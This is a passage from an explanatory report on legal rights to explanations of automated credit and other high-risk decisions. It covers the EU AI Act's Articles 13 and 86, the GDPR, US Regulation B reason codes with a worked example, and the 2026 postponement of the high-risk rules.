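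Article 13 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring interpretable design. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that assess credit or select job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that deployers, the organisations that use them, can interpret the outputs and use them appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that include the system's accuracy, its limits and, where applicable, information for explaining its outputs. If the lender bought its score from an outside firm, that firm would owe this information to the lender, not to the applicant.

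It isn't clear how much a provider must understand to comply with Article 13. The article doesn't ban neural networks or say what counts as interpreting an output. A table of Shapley credits might be enough, despite the limits of that method.

Under Article 86, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 86*, someone significantly harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system's output may ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right excludes systems used in critical infrastructure. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects it to have limited practical impact alongside the GDPR. However, the GDPR right mainly covers decisions made solely by automated means, while Article 86 also covers decisions a person makes using a system's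 output, such as when a loan officer relies on a score. BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

US credit law has required reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender must name the actual factors, not just say that the applicant's score was too low, even if the applicant can't see what those factors have to do with repayment. For example, a lender that refused a loan because the applicant applied after noon would have to say so. The statute makes no exception for complex models.

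The official commentary on Regulation B describes two ways for a lender to choose which reasons to give for denying credit. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the cut-off. The two methods can produce different reasons because the averages can differ.

| Factor | Refused applicant's points | Average applicant's points | Points lost | Barely approved applicant's points | Points lost |
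|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Missed payments | −80 | −20 | 60 | −40 | 40 |
| Years at address | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 | −10 |

Missed payments are the top reason in both comparisons. The short stay at the address is as important as income in the first, but it isn't a reason in the second because the refused applicant did better on it than people who barely qualified. Both methods are lawful, and the lender doesn't have to say which one it used. It also doesn't have to give the points or explain how a factor hurt the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The applicant learns which factors counted most but not their relative weights, and could easily try to improve the wrong one.

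The OECD's principle on transparency and explainability covers both openness and interpretability. Under it, organisations should be open by promoting a general understanding of AI and making people aware when they are dealing with it. For interpretability, they should provide plain information about the data, factors and logic behind an output, but only "where feasible and useful". Governments have adopted the principle as a recommendation, so applicants can't enforce it. The Court of Justice was stricter in 2025, ruling that complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining a decision.

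### What applies in December 2026

The EU has postponed most of the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the main starting date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses that now have until December 2027.

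Article 86 isn't in the postponed part of the Act, but it depends on that part. A Commission presentation in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025) explains that no system legally counts as high-risk until the rules for classifying systems apply. The right in Article 86 may therefore be in force but have no practical effect. The presentation was about the original proposal, but the final regulation postpones the same classification rules, so the point still holds.

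| Duty | Mainly secures | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | Openness | Applies since 2 August 2026; older generative systems had until 2 December to start marking content |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Openness | Applies since August 2025; models released before then have until August 2027 |
| California's frontier AI law | Openness | Applies since 1 January 2026 |
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | Both | Applies since May 2018 |
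| US credit law | Interpretability of a single decision | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Interpretability for deployers, through design and disclosure | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Both | No practical effect before December 2027 |
| OECD principle | Both | Not binding |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the extended deadline for the older general-purpose models. Most of the AI Act's duties to disclose already apply, but most of its duties to explain do not yet. This is partly because explanation is technically harder, but also because the EU postponed all the high-risk rules together, including several that require only records and documentation.

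The Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their developers later change the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If a private lender starts using a score in 2027 and never significantly changes it, an applicant refused in 2029 might therefore have no claim under Article 86, but could still use the GDPR.

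### What a claimant still cannot obtain

An applicant refused credit by an automated system in the EU can now demand an explanation they can understand, but has no general right to the formula, the parameters or the code. The Court of Justice noted that the law doesn't necessarily require lenders to disclose the full algorithm. If the lender calls any of the information a trade secret, a regulator or judge decides whether the applicant sees it.

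The applicant also has no sure way to check that the explanation is true. The Austrian expert wanted CK to have other people's scores so that she could check it herself. The Court gave her no automatic right to them and left an authority or court to decide how much of any protected information she could see. This is a serious gap, because the score that the agency first sent CK suggested that the operator had no reason to refuse her.

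Evidence of discrimination is even harder to get. The right of access covers the applicant's own data and decision, but bias of the kind found in Amsterdam appears only when someone counts the errors across many people. A claimant who suspects such bias usually needs a regulator, a journalist or other applicants to gather the figures. These rights to an explanation also don't require a lender to justify the weight it gives each factor, as critics who put justification first would want.

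If a loan officer decides without relying heavily on the score, an applicant in the EU can't yet use Article 86 of the AI Act and may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR. An American applicant gets the principal reasons, but not their weights, whether a person or a model makes the decision. A defendant in Wisconsin gets the COMPAS scores and a warning that the weighting is secret.

If nobody has fully worked out how a neural network works, a judge couldn't fully explain it to the claimant, even after examining every file behind it. The judge could rule that the company hadn't explained its decision and order it to try again. The company might then switch to a simpler model, or keep the network and give the claimant a few examples of what would have changed the result.
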